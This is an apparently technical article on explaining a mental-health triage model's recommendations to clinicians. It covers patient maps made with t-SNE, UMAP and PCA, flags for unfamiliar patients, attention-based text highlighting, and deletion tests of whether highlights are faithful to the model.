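A single extra point can even destroy the clusters. In one experiment, they drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others. In so many dimensions, that point was closer to most of the 400 than any other member of their group was, so it took up much of their neighbour probability and the two clusters disappeared. They also tried this on 2,225 BBC news articles, embedded with a RoBERTa model, the same family as the Oxford encoder. Adding 220 such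 points halved the map's silhouette score.

These points were chosen to distort the map, and ordinary referrals are unlikely to distort it as much. But a short, generic administrative note might have an embedding near the average for all patients, so builders who redraw the map for each new patient should check that the past patients stay in place.

### Patients unlike anyone in the training data

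A map would be especially useful for showing that a patient is unlike anyone the model was trained on. Taylor warns that the model's recommendation for such a patient would probably be wrong. Seeing the patient's cross far from every cluster would alert the clinician.

t-SNE is badly suited to this because of its first step. A patient's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away everyone else is. If the nearest past patients are at squared distances of 1,000 and 1,002, the program treats them much as it would treat patients at distances of 1 and 3. It then tries to draw the new patient close to them.

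Bergam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an outlier can appear from the other points. They divide the gap between the outlier and the other points by the width of the group those points form (or by 1, if the group is narrower). In any final t-SNE layout of many points, this ratio is at most about 3.27, whatever the data. A gap three times as wide as the rest of the map would still be obvious, so the theorem alone isn't a serious worry for clinicians. The experiments are more troubling, because the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, although all 50 were outliers in the full data. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles left the topic clusters looking as clear as before.

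A patient with a condition that none of the five teams treats could therefore appear at the edge of the psychosis cluster. The recommendation, the probability and the map would be consistent with each other, and the clinician would get no warning from any of them.

### The case for these maps

de Bodt and colleagues defend maps of this kind as tools for exploration. Their review came out of a 2024 seminar, and its 21 authors include a creator of UMAP. They compare two-dimensional maps to microscopes, because both can reveal things that researchers weren't looking for. In their own work, maps had exposed clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples. They accept that distortion is inevitable and that a misleading picture is hard to put out of one's mind, but they point out that clustering programs, which attract less criticism, arguably distort data more by forcing every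 case into a group.

Methods that preserve neighbours are a good choice for mapping patients described by many variables. Older methods designed to preserve every distance often fail on such data, because the distances are all similar and a flat page cannot reproduce them. t-SNE and UMAP avoid this problem by preserving only which patients are near each other.

The additive shift can be an advantage. Suppose the distances of 1 and 9 in the example reflect the patients' conditions, and the extra 99 comes from irrelevant variation in how individual staff write. If this variation adds about the same amount to every pair, t-SNE removes it and recovers the two groups, a benefit Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But the map would look the same if the extra 99 were clinically important variation between patients. In that case, two psychosis patients would be almost as different from each other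 as from anyone else, and calling one of them "typical" would mean very little.

This defence applies better to the people who build the model than to clinicians. A researcher who sees a strange cluster can investigate it before drawing conclusions, but a clinician has to make a decision about one patient. The Oxford researchers could use the map to look for mislabelled referrals, or for clusters that correspond to clinic sites, even if they never showed it to a clinical team.

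### Choosing a method

The main alternatives to t-SNE are UMAP and principal component analysis (PCA). UMAP is also designed to keep neighbours together, but it pulls them in more strongly and so produces tighter clusters. PCA finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and plots each patient's position along the first two. The plot shows those two directions without distortion but discards the variation in all the others.

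de Bodt and colleagues compared the methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers, as in the Oxford model. t-SNE and UMAP both produced clusters that matched topics such as mathematics and video games. UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE picked out smaller ones, such as individual countries. PCA produced a blur, since its two directions captured only 6.6 per cent of the variation. Across all four of their datasets, t-SNE was best at preserving local neighbourhoods, and PCA was among the best at preserving the overall arrangement.

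| | t-SNE | UMAP | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to preserve | Near neighbours | Near neighbours | Directions of greatest variation |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Many small topic clusters | Larger, tighter clusters | A blur |
| Extreme outliers included in the data | Often at the edge of a cluster | Often inside a cluster | Usually apart from the rest |
| One added point at the average | Can destroy the clusters | Usually less damage | Little change |
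| Rule for a new patient | None in the standard method | None in the standard method | Built in |

PCA may work better on a triage model than it did on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia embeddings came from a general language model, whereas training pushes the Oxford embeddings to differ by team. Four directions are enough to separate the averages of five groups. Builders should check how much of the variation the first two directions capture. If they capture 60 per cent, PCA is a serious option.

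PCA's advantage with outliers may not apply to a new patient, though. In the experiments by Bergam and colleagues, the outliers were in the data when PCA computed its directions, so they could influence the result. A new patient arrives after the directions are fixed. If this patient is unusual only in ways that the two directions don't capture, PCA will place the cross among the typical patients.

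### Choosing what to plot

The builder has to decide which of a patient's five summaries to plot. If the map uses the summary for each patient's recommended team, the psychosis patients' points would come from the psychosis weights and the older adults' points from the older adults' weights. The clusters could then separate because the program had weighted the records differently, even if the patients were similar.

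Joining the five summaries into one list of 3,840 numbers avoids this. The squared distance between two patients is then the sum of the squared distances between their five pairs of summaries, so every team's summary contributes. Another option is to draw a separate map for each team, using that team's summary for every patient. The psychosis map would show how the new patient compares with everyone else on the features that matter for psychosis. Averaging the five summaries is simpler, but differences between patients can cancel out.

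The builder also has to choose which patients to show. The prototype shows the training patients, but their labels helped arrange the embeddings, so they will usually look more separated than new patients. A map of the 4,272 evaluation patients would show more fairly how well the model separates new referrals, though the smaller teams might have few points on it.

### Placing the new patient

Standard t-SNE produces a list of positions, not a formula that converts 768 numbers into two, so it has no rule for a patient who arrives after the map is finished. Builders have several ways round this:

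- They can run t-SNE again with the new patient included. Modern software can handle millions of points, so speed isn't a serious obstacle. But other patients may move, and clinicians would have to learn a new map for every referral.
- They can keep the old points fixed and move only the new one until the divergence stops falling. The map stays familiar, but the new patient still has neighbour probabilities that add up to 1, so the cross tends to end up near someone.
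- They can put the cross at the average position of the nearest past patients. If six of the ten nearest are at (0, 0) in one cluster and four are at (10, 0) in another, the cross lands at (4, 0), where there may be no patients at all. This does at least signal a mixed case, although an empty space on the map isn't a type of patient.
- They can train a second neural network to convert embeddings into map positions. This "parametric" version gives a fixed rule for every new patient. Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026), in *PTOLEMY*, use parametric UMAP in a tool that maps the steps of a data analysis. The network will also give a position to a record that makes no sense.

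Taylor and colleagues write that the red cross marks the "relative location" of the new patient, but they don't state how they placed it. Taylor's own account doesn't explain this either, and neither account gives the perplexity or the starting layout. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether a cross inside a cluster reflects a close match in the full space or a side effect of the placement method.

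Builders can test any placement rule on patients whose outcome they already know. They would apply the rule to each of the 4,272 evaluation patients, without using the label, and count how many land mainly among patients whom the same team accepted. They should report this count for each team and list the patients for whom the map and the classifier point to different teams, since these cases are the most likely to confuse clinicians.

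### Checking the map

Neighbour overlap is a simple check on the drawing. The builder finds a patient's nearest neighbours in the full space and on the map, then counts how many appear in both lists. Here is an invented example with five neighbours:

| | Nearest five patients |
|---|---|
| In the full space | 12, 31, 47, 58, 90 |
| On the map | 12, 47, 58, 63, 77 |
| In both | 12, 47, 58 |

The overlap is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Patients 63 and 77 are false neighbours, who appear close on the map but aren't among the nearest in the full space. Patients 31 and 90 are missing neighbours. Two standard measures capture these errors: trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, and continuity penalises missing ones. Both give larger penalties when the ranks differ more.

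The average overlap for the whole map can be high even when nearly all of the new patient's neighbours are false. The program can instead calculate the overlap for each new patient and hide the map if it is too low, though there is no natural threshold for this. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) point out in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* that such measures help in comparing maps but are hard to interpret for a single map, and that some depend on settings such as the number of neighbours counted.

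They propose a different check that separates errors in the neighbour relationships from errors in the drawing. It uses the neighbour weights that t-SNE or UMAP calculates before drawing the map. A patient's precision is the share of this weight that goes to patients with the same label. If a psychosis patient has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for two other psychosis patients and 0.2 for a perinatal patient, the precision is 0.8. Recall is based on how many of the patients with the same label are among the neighbours at all. Raising the perplexity tends to increase recall and reduce precision.

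If two teams overlap on the map and precision is low, the embeddings mix their patients, and no drawing method will fix that. If precision and recall are both high, the drawing is probably causing the overlap. High precision is not independent evidence that the teams' patients differ, because the model trained on the same labels.

Builders should also draw the map several times, with different starting layouts and perplexities, and place the same patient on each version. If the cross lands in the psychosis cluster in 19 of 20 runs, its position doesn't depend much on chance. If it lands there in only 11, a single map would give clinicians false confidence. Repeated runs can't reveal an error that occurs every time, however. For example, t-SNE may draw an outlier next to the same cluster in all 20.

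### Listing similar patients and flagging unfamiliar ones

A list of the nearest past patients avoids the problem of drawing a map, because the program can find those patients in the full embedding space. Wootton and colleagues' tool also calculates similarity from the full embeddings and uses the map only for navigation. A triage list might show the ten most similar referrals, the team that accepted each one and, where privacy rules allow, a short summary of the notes.

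The program should leave the patient's own earlier referrals out of the list of similar patients. Their notes may overlap heavily with the current record, so they could fill the top of the list and push other patients down. Patients of the older adults' teams may also appear often simply because there are so many of them.

The list shows which past patients the model treats as similar to the new one. Unlike a prototype network, though, the classifier doesn't reach its recommendation by comparing patients. The list also always contains ten patients, even if none of them is similar to the new one, so the display needs to show how close they are.

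One simple measure is the average distance to the ten nearest training patients. The raw number means nothing to a clinician, so the program should compare it with the same measure for patients whom the model didn't train on. If *m* of *n* such patients have an average distance at least as large as the new patient's, the conformity score is (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1). In this invented example, *n* is 999 and the map shows both new patients in the psychosis cluster:

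| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of the ten nearest patients | 9 psychosis, 1 older adults | 8 psychosis, 1 older adults, 1 perinatal |
| Average distance to them | 5.8 | 14.2 |
| Comparison patients at least as far away | 430 | 4 |
| Conformity score | 0.431 | 0.005 |

The map and the list of teams make the two patients look alike, but only 4 of the 999 comparison patients were as far from their neighbours as Patient B. The display could show a warning that the training data contain few similar patients, with a request to triage from the notes alone. If the service flags scores of 0.05 or less, it should flag no more than about 5 per cent of patients from the same population as the comparison group. Builders should check this rate for each team, since a small team's patients may have distant neighbours simply because the training data contain so few of them.

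The score's main weakness is that it depends on the embeddings. Training teaches the model to keep information that separates the five teams, and the model may discard everything else. If it discards a patient's most unusual feature, the embedding will look ordinary and the distance will be small. Builders could calculate a second score from the language model as it was before triage training, because that version was not trained to separate the five teams.

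Builders could test the warning realistically on Oxford Health's records by calculating conformity scores for patients of the excluded general CMHTs and crisis teams and counting how many fall below the threshold. If a threshold that flags 5 per cent of ordinary patients flags 60 per cent of these, the warning would catch many of the referrals for which the model has no right answer. If it flags only 6 per cent, clinicians shouldn't assume that a patient without a warning belongs with any of the five teams.

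## Highlighting the text the model weighted

A list of similar patients doesn't help a clinician find the important sentences in the new patient's own record, which may run to thousands of words. The prototype's shaded notes are meant to help with this, but the shading shows only which text the model weighted, not whether that text made the recommended team more or less likely.

### From medical codes to mental health teams

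Label-wise attention comes from medical coding. After a hospital stay, trained coders read the notes and assign International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. There are thousands of codes, and the evidence for one may be a few words in a long document. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) conjectured that these short passages could be anywhere in the document and would differ from code to code, so they built a model called CAML that gives each code its own attention weights.

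The calculation has four steps. A label *t* is a code in CAML and a team in the triage model. The list of numbers the encoder produces for token *j* is **h**ⱼ.

1. **Attention score.** Training sets a list of numbers **u**ₜ for each label. The program multiplies it by the token's list, number by number, and adds the results: *e*ₜⱼ = **u**ₜ · **h**ⱼ.
2. **Softmax.** The program turns the attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1 over the whole document: *a*ₜⱼ = exp(*e*ₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₜₖ).
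3. **Summary.** It adds up the tokens' lists, each multiplied by its weight: **v**ₜ = Σⱼ *a*ₜⱼ**h**ⱼ.
4. **Final score.** It compares the summary with a second trained list and adds a constant: *s*ₜ = **β**ₜ · **v**ₜ + *b*ₜ.

CAML turns each final score into a separate probability because one patient can have many codes, whereas the triage model turns its five scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

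The separate weights made CAML more accurate. On average, 71 per cent of the eight codes it ranked most probable were correct, compared with 58 per cent for a similar network without attention.

Later models changed the first step and the encoder. *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (2020) describes LAAT, which calculates the attention score as **u**ₜ · tanh(**Ph**ⱼ). **P** is a grid of trained numbers, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. LAAT's attention did better than CAML's when both used the same encoder. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) kept LAAT's formula but used a pretrained language model as the encoder. PLM-ICD splits long documents into segments, as the triage model does.

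In earlier experiments, BERT, a relative of RoBERTa, did much worse than LAAT when BERT had only one summary per document. With all 8,921 codes, BERT's F1 score was 0.41 and LAAT's was 0.58. With only the 50 most common codes, the scores were closer, at 0.65 for BERT and 0.72 for LAAT. The two models also have different encoders, so label-wise attention may not explain all of the difference. Because the triage model has just five labels, the coding results are weak evidence that separate weights make it more accurate. The clearer benefit of separate weights is that each team has its own to display.

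Taylor and colleagues give the tanh formula for the triage model, so the model uses the LAAT and PLM-ICD version of attention. They describe the last step only as a network with one or more layers. The number of layers affects how easily builders can work out what each token contributed, so builders should check it in the code before they design a display.

### How a physician rated CAML's snippets

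Mullenbach and colleagues also tested whether a doctor would accept the weighted text as evidence. They randomly sampled 100 predicted codes and extracted the most heavily weighted four-word phrase for each, with five words of context on either side. They compared these with phrases from three other methods: a network without attention, logistic regression on single words, and a program that looked for the phrase most similar to the code's official description. One physician, who was not told which method had produced each snippet, selected those that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

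| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues don't say whether the first column includes the second. If it does, the physician found 54 of CAML's 100 snippets inadequate, and if not, 32. With one rater and 100 codes, a difference of two is too small to rank the top two methods. The description method also had an advantage, because the researchers left out cases where it found no matching words.

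The physician found the description method's snippets about as useful as CAML's, even though the method never used CAML's weights. The ratings therefore measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, rather than faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what the model's output depends on. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses the two separately and tests faithfulness by deleting the highlighted text or by keeping only that text.

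In one obvious failure, CAML's snippet for a code meaning systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was about leaking heart valves, and the physician did not select it. Logistic regression found a passage that mentioned "pump systolic dysfunction", and the physician marked that passage as highly informative.

Triage may be harder to explain with snippets than coding is. A discharge summary often names the condition, whereas the evidence for choosing an older adults' team may build up over several notes. Taylor saw some of this difference in the prototype's fictional examples. The model weighted clear signs of schizophrenia most heavily in a note about suspected psychosis, but spread its weight over much of the text in a record about memory problems.

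### When the darkest word counts against the team

One trained list, **u**ₜ, determines how much attention weight a token gets, and a different one, **β**ₜ, determines how that token affects the team's final score. A heavily weighted token therefore doesn't necessarily raise the score.

Because the summary is a weighted sum, the final score can be split into one part for each token:

*s*ₜ = Σⱼ *a*ₜⱼ(**β**ₜ · **h**ⱼ) + *b*ₜ

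The part in brackets is the token score, which is what the final score would be, before adding the constant, if that token had all the weight. The token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its token score.

Here is an invented record of three tokens, for which the model recommends the psychosis team. The constant is zero.

| Token | Attention score | Weight | Token score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
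| forgetful | 1.8 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| voices | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| suspicious | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.8, the psychosis team's final score. A display based on weights would make "forgetful" the darkest word, twice as dark as "voices". "Forgetful" is the only one of the three words that lowers the psychosis team's score, but a clinician would take it as the main reason for recommending that team.

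A signed display would use one colour for tokens that raise the score and another for tokens that lower it. "Voices" would be dark blue, "suspicious" pale blue and "forgetful" medium orange. The clinician could then see both the main evidence for the psychosis team and a reason to consider the older adults' team.

The zero point in a signed display is partly arbitrary. The weights always sum to 1, so adding 1 to every token score and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves the final score unchanged. But the contribution of "forgetful" would go from −0.6 to 0, and its orange shading would disappear. Builders can avoid this by comparing each token score with the weighted average, which is 0.8 here. Multiplying the differences by the weights gives −1.08 for "forgetful", 0.96 for "voices" and 0.12 for "suspicious". These figures don't depend on the zero point, and they show which tokens score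 above or below the average for this record.

The score splits neatly into contributions only if the last step has a single layer. If it has more, builders need to approximate the contributions, for example with gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when part of the input changes slightly.

The same problem has appeared in tests on real models. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes a way to check whether the part of an input with the largest explanation weight moves the prediction in the direction the explanation implies. Raw attention weights, which have no sign, were among the worst performers. Methods that combined attention with gradients largely avoided the error. Some of the examples were regions of images, so the results don't show how often the darkest word in a triage note would count against the recommended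 team. Builders can count this by calculating both displays for the evaluation records.

### Other gaps between shade and influence

Even a signed display assigns each colour to a position in the text, and the numbers at that position contain information from elsewhere. In CAML, each position combined ten neighbouring words. In the triage model, the information can come from anywhere in the same segment, which may be 512 tokens long. The numbers for "the" in "the voices tell him to leave" may contain a lot of information about the voices, so a dark "the" is not necessarily a mistake. The word "appointment" may be dark because of a sentence 200 tokens earlier. Shorter segments keep the information closer to its source but give the encoder less context.

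The weights also have to sum to 1. The softmax depends only on the differences between attention scores, so three tokens that all score 5 get a third of the weight each, and so do three tokens that all score −5. A record containing only appointment letters therefore still has a total weight of 1. If the display gives the largest weight in each record the darkest colour, some word in those letters will be as dark as the clearest sign of psychosis in another patient's record.

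Shading also cannot show that the patient denied a symptom. One of the prototype's fictional notes describes a man who denies hearing anything, "let alone voices", although the clinician concludes that he is responding to hallucinations. The encoder may well have handled the denial correctly, but dark shading on "voices" would look the same whether the model had treated the word as a denial or as a symptom. Another fictional note records no apparent problem with cognition. If "cognition" were dark, a hurried reader might assume that the patient had such a problem. Readers can also mistake a relative's symptoms, or symptoms the patient had years ago, for the patient's current ones.

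### Words, phrases or sentences

The smallest unit a display can shade is the token, which may be only part of a word. The prototype prints some words with gaps between the fragments, as in "pre occup ying". A working display should join them. Adding the fragments' weights gives the share of the summary that comes from the whole word.

Shading single words lets a clinician scan a page quickly, but it makes it easy to miss the "not" before "voices". Phrases provide more context and are closer to what people mark as evidence. Li and colleagues had medical professionals mark the evidence for ICD codes in 150 discharge summaries. They marked about 2.4 passages for each code, with an average length of 5.4 tokens. A display that shows only the best phrase, as CAML's evaluation did, would leave out much of the evidence they marked.

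Highlighting whole sentences is the safest choice for triage, because a sentence usually includes any denial and makes it clear whose symptom it is. This requires a rule for combining word weights, and the rule can change which sentence is darkest. Suppose a 5-word sentence has a total weight of 0.10 and a 40-word sentence has 0.20. Adding the weights makes the long sentence darker, while averaging them makes the short one darker, at 0.02 per word against 0.005. Adding shows how much of the summary came from each sentence, but it favours long ones. Clinical notes also contain headings and fragments that a program may not divide correctly into sentences.

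Builders can combine word and sentence highlighting by shading a sentence lightly and its most heavily weighted words more darkly. Li and colleagues mention a coding network published in 2021 that calculates separate attention weights for words and sentences. The triage model has only token weights, so builders would have to calculate the sentence shading from those.

### Setting the colour scale and the threshold

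Taylor and colleagues don't specify what weight gets the darkest colour. The choice matters a lot because records vary so much in length. If every token had the same weight, each would get about 0.00076 in a record of median length (1,323 tokens) and 0.00009 in one of 11,427 tokens. On a fixed scale of raw weights, the long record could look almost blank.

| Darkest colour means | Advantage | Drawback |
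|---|---|---|
| Largest weight in this note | Easy to find the main passage in each note | A note about a phone call has a word as dark as any in a full assessment |
| Largest weight in this record | Notes from one patient are comparable | Every record has a very dark word |
| A fixed raw weight | The same colour always means the same weight | Long records look pale |
| A fixed multiple of an equal share | Partly adjusts for length | Longer records can reach higher multiples |

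For the last option, the program multiplies a token's weight by the number of tokens in the record, which gives the weight as a multiple of an equal share. A weight of 0.01 is 13 times an equal share in the median record and 114 times an equal share in the longer one.

Scaling by record suits a clinician reading about one patient. It also matches the calculation, because the softmax runs over the whole joined record. Weights in different notes are therefore directly comparable, and scaling each note separately discards that comparison.

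Most displays also need a threshold, or faint colour will cover the page. Li and colleagues extract either a fixed number of tokens or a fixed percentage. A fixed number keeps the reading short but may cut off evidence in a complicated case. With a fixed percentage, the number of tokens grows with the record, so 5 per cent is 66 tokens in the median record and 571 in the longer one. A third option is to shade the most heavily weighted tokens until they account for, say, 80 per cent of the weight. In the three-token example, this rule would shade "forgetful" and "voices", whereas shading only the top token would show the clinician only the word that counts against the psychosis team.

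The number of tokens needed to reach 80 per cent of the weight shows how concentrated the weight is. A few phrases may be enough, but if it takes half the record, no passage stands out. Perplexity, which t-SNE uses to count effective neighbours, can also count effective tokens. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 2.5. When the count is close to the number of tokens in the record, the display should include a note that the model gave no passage much more weight than the rest, rather than darken a word that came slightly ahead.

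### One team's highlights or two

The model calculates a set of weights for each of the five teams, and the display can show more than one set. Showing only the recommended team's highlights keeps the page simple and suits a case where that team has a probability of 0.98. When two teams have similar probabilities, two copies of the record side by side, each with one team's highlights, would help the clinician compare the evidence.

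The two copies need careful labelling. Each team's weights sum to 1, so even a team with almost no chance of being recommended has dark passages. The same sentence may be dark for both teams. Signed contributions are more useful here, because the probabilities depend on the differences between the teams' scores. If "voices" adds 1.2 to the psychosis team's score and 1.5 to the older adults' team's, it favours the older adults' team over the psychosis team, even though both copies would show it in blue. A single view could colour each passage by the difference, provided the builders have dealt with the arbitrary zero for both teams.

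Showing all five teams would be too much for routine use. A second team could appear only when its probability is above a set level, or when the clinician asks for it.

### Keeping the rest of the record in view

A display can list the most heavily weighted passages on one page instead of shading them in the full record. For a record of 11,000 tokens, this would save a lot of scrolling and give the clinician something to quote to another team. But a short excerpt can leave out who wrote the note, when they wrote it and what came next. Each excerpt should therefore show the date and the author's role, with a link that opens the full note at that sentence. The link also makes errors easier to catch, because a clinician can see, for example, that "memory" was part of a building's name.

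The greater danger is that clinicians will skip the unshaded text. In one fictional note, a man has stood on a railway track for half an hour, leaving it to fate whether a train would kill him. This is among the most urgent facts in his record, but the model may give it little weight, leaving the sentence pale, if it doesn't help distinguish the psychosis team from the others.

Builders can reduce this risk by keeping the full record as the main view and using the excerpts as an index to it. They can also put the latest risk assessment in a fixed place, however much weight the model gave it, and mark the notes the clinician hasn't opened. They could show the highlights only after the clinician has read the record once, but this would lose much of the time the highlights are meant to save. Only trials can establish whether any of these measures changes what clinicians read.

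## Testing whether the highlighted text drives the recommendation

If clinicians read the highlighted passages first, builders need to test whether the recommendation depends on them by changing the record and running the model again. Reading the highlights isn't enough, because a passage can look like an excellent reason for a recommendation but have almost no effect on it.

### Faithful highlights and plausible ones

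A highlight can be plausible, in that it convinces a person, without being faithful to what the model's output depends on. The reverse can also happen. Here is an invented record for which the model recommends the psychosis team:

| Text deleted | Probability for the psychosis team |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| "hears voices at night" | 0.89 |
| "seen at Mill Lane clinic" | 0.35 |

Shading the words about voices would be plausible but not faithful, because a clinician would accept them as a reason for the recommendation even though deleting them barely changes the model's probability. Shading the clinic's name would be faithful, but a clinician would not find it plausible, because a building is a poor reason for choosing a team. If deleting "hears voices at night" had cut the probability to 0.35, shading those words would have been both faithful and plausible.

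Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, describe more extreme cases, in which a long list of numbers may describe a calculation exactly but mean nothing to a doctor, or a short, readable summary may have no connection with the calculation. To try to get explanations that were both accurate and understandable, they trained a simple model to imitate a complicated one, a variant of CAML. For each of 8,922 medical codes, a linear regression used the words in a discharge summary to predict the complicated model's output. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79, and the simple model's explanations scored higher for plausibility than the original's.

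Wood-Doughty and colleagues treat agreement between the two models' outputs as faithfulness, but the models can agree for different reasons. If nearly every patient who hears voices attends Mill Lane, a simple model that uses the word "voices" will match a complicated one that uses the address. Builders have to change the complicated model's own input to find out which words it depends on.

### Deleting the highlighted text, or keeping only that text

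Researchers usually score such changes with two measures. Both start from the probability that the model, given the whole record, assigns to the recommended team.

- Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls when the highlighted text is missing. A large fall means that the recommendation depended on the text.
- Sufficiency is how far it falls when the model gets only the highlighted text. A small fall means that the text was nearly enough on its own, so a low sufficiency score is a good one.

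In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) explain that the highlights probably include many unimportant words if comprehensiveness is low, and probably leave out important ones if sufficiency is high.

Here is a test with invented numbers, in which the highlights cover the darkest tenth of the text:

| Text given to the model | Probability for the recommended team | Fall |
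|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.90 | |
| Everything except the darkest tenth | 0.85 | 0.05 (comprehensiveness) |
| Everything except a random tenth | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| The darkest tenth alone | 0.40 | 0.50 (sufficiency) |

Deleting a random tenth of the text weakened the recommendation slightly more than deleting the highlighted text did, so this test gives no evidence that the recommendation depends more on the highlighted text than on any other text. Without the third row, a builder might report only that deleting the highlighted text weakened the recommendation. The display should not describe the highlighting as the reason for the recommendation.

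The last row, where the model had only the highlights, is harder to interpret. The recommended team's probability fell by more than half, to 0.40, so the highlights are not enough by themselves. But 0.40 is twice an equal share among five teams, and the team may still have ranked first. The table needs another row showing the probability when the model has only a random tenth of the record. If that is also 0.40, the highlights contain no more useful evidence than a random selection. If it is 0.15, they contain more, even though the model can do without them when it has the rest of the record.

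A single record is weak evidence either way, because a randomly chosen tenth of its text might include the most important sentence. Builders need to test many random selections across many records.

When a probability is close to 1, a large effect can also show up as only a small change. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 divides the odds by about ten, as does a fall from 0.90 to 0.47. A model as accurate as the Oxford one may give many probabilities above 0.99, so builders should record the change in the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as well as the change in the probability *p*.

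### What the test can get wrong

Deletion produces text unlike the training data. If a program keeps only the most strongly highlighted tokens, the model may get "voices night not team" instead of a clinical note. The predicted probability may then fall because evidence is missing or because the text is broken, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Deleting single words can also reverse the meaning, as when "no evidence of psychosis" loses its "no". Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text. The random selections should take the same form as the highlighted ones, because deleting scattered words damages a note differently from deleting whole sentences.

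The Oxford model cuts records into segments of fixed length, so deleting a sentence moves every later cut. In a very long record, the deletion also lets in old text that the length limit had excluded. Builders can avoid both effects by replacing the sentence with a neutral placeholder of the same length, although the placeholder is itself unusual text.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that the usual measures remove or keep whole words, so a word that barely qualifies for highlighting counts as much as the most important one. They propose removing part of the numbers the model uses to represent each word, in proportion to the word's importance score. This uses more of the information in the scores, but the altered input no longer matches any possible written record, and clinicians may find the result harder to understand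 than the effect of deleting a sentence.

Copied passages are a bigger problem in health records. Staff often paste earlier text into new notes, so "hears voices at night" might appear in an assessment and in four later notes. Deleting one copy may leave the probability at 0.89, while deleting all five might cut it to 0.40. A builder who deletes only the copy with the darkest highlight would wrongly conclude that the sentence doesn't matter. A program can find near-identical sentences and delete them together, but it will miss the same information recorded in another form, such as a prescription for an antipsychotic drug.

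The Oxford results suggest that such repetition is common, because discarding half of an average record reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. Deleting almost any single passage from such a record may have little effect. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the highlight is wrong or that the record contains plenty of other evidence for the same team.

### The dispute over attention weights

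The Oxford highlights use attention weights, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on eight classification and two question-answering datasets. Two of the classification tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and one to distinguish two kinds of anaemia. In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) divide Jain and Wallace's case into two arguments.

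In an argument about consistency, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The gradients and leave-one-out results mostly agreed with each other, but the attention weights agreed only weakly with either. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this argument convincing.

The other argument is that very different weights can produce the same output. In the invented three-word record from the previous section, "forgetful", "voices" and "suspicious" had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and token scores of −1, 4 and 2, which gave the psychosis team a final score of 0.8. Weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 also give 0.8, but the display would then leave "voices" blank instead of fairly dark. Jain and Wallace searched for such alternatives in real models and found them easily. They concluded that the original weights could not be a faithful explanation of the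 output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention weights can't be set freely, because a trained part of the network calculates them. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and picked new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that a model could learn to produce the alternatives. The existence of alternatives is also unsurprising, since film reviews in the tests had 179 weights on average and the new weights only had to reproduce one output number. Attention could still be one valid explanation among several.

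"Attention is not not Explanation" backs up its reply to "Attention is not Explanation" with experiments. The first retrained the models with every attention weight equal. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and the paper comments that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The weights mattered more in the medical tasks, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

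They then trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different weights, and tested the original and alternative weights in a simple network that processed each word without its context. If the original weights identify informative words, they should help this network more than the alternatives do.

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
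| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The results support Wiegreffe and Pinter for diabetes, where the original weights were far more useful than the alternatives, but not for anaemia, where the alternatives worked just as well.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises a test by Serrano and Smith (2019), who removed words in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's decision changed. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the words' importance better than attention alone.

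The three-word record shows why this can happen. Suppose the model recommends the psychosis team when its score is above 0. "Forgetful" has the largest weight, so a ranking by attention removes it first. The remaining weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still sum to 1, and the score rises from 0.8 to 3.5. Removing "voices" next leaves a score of 2, so the recommendation stays the same. In this simple model, the gradient of the final score with respect to a token's weight is its token score, so attention times gradient equals the token's contribution. Ranking by attention times gradient puts "voices" first, and removing that one word lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.57, which changes the recommendation.

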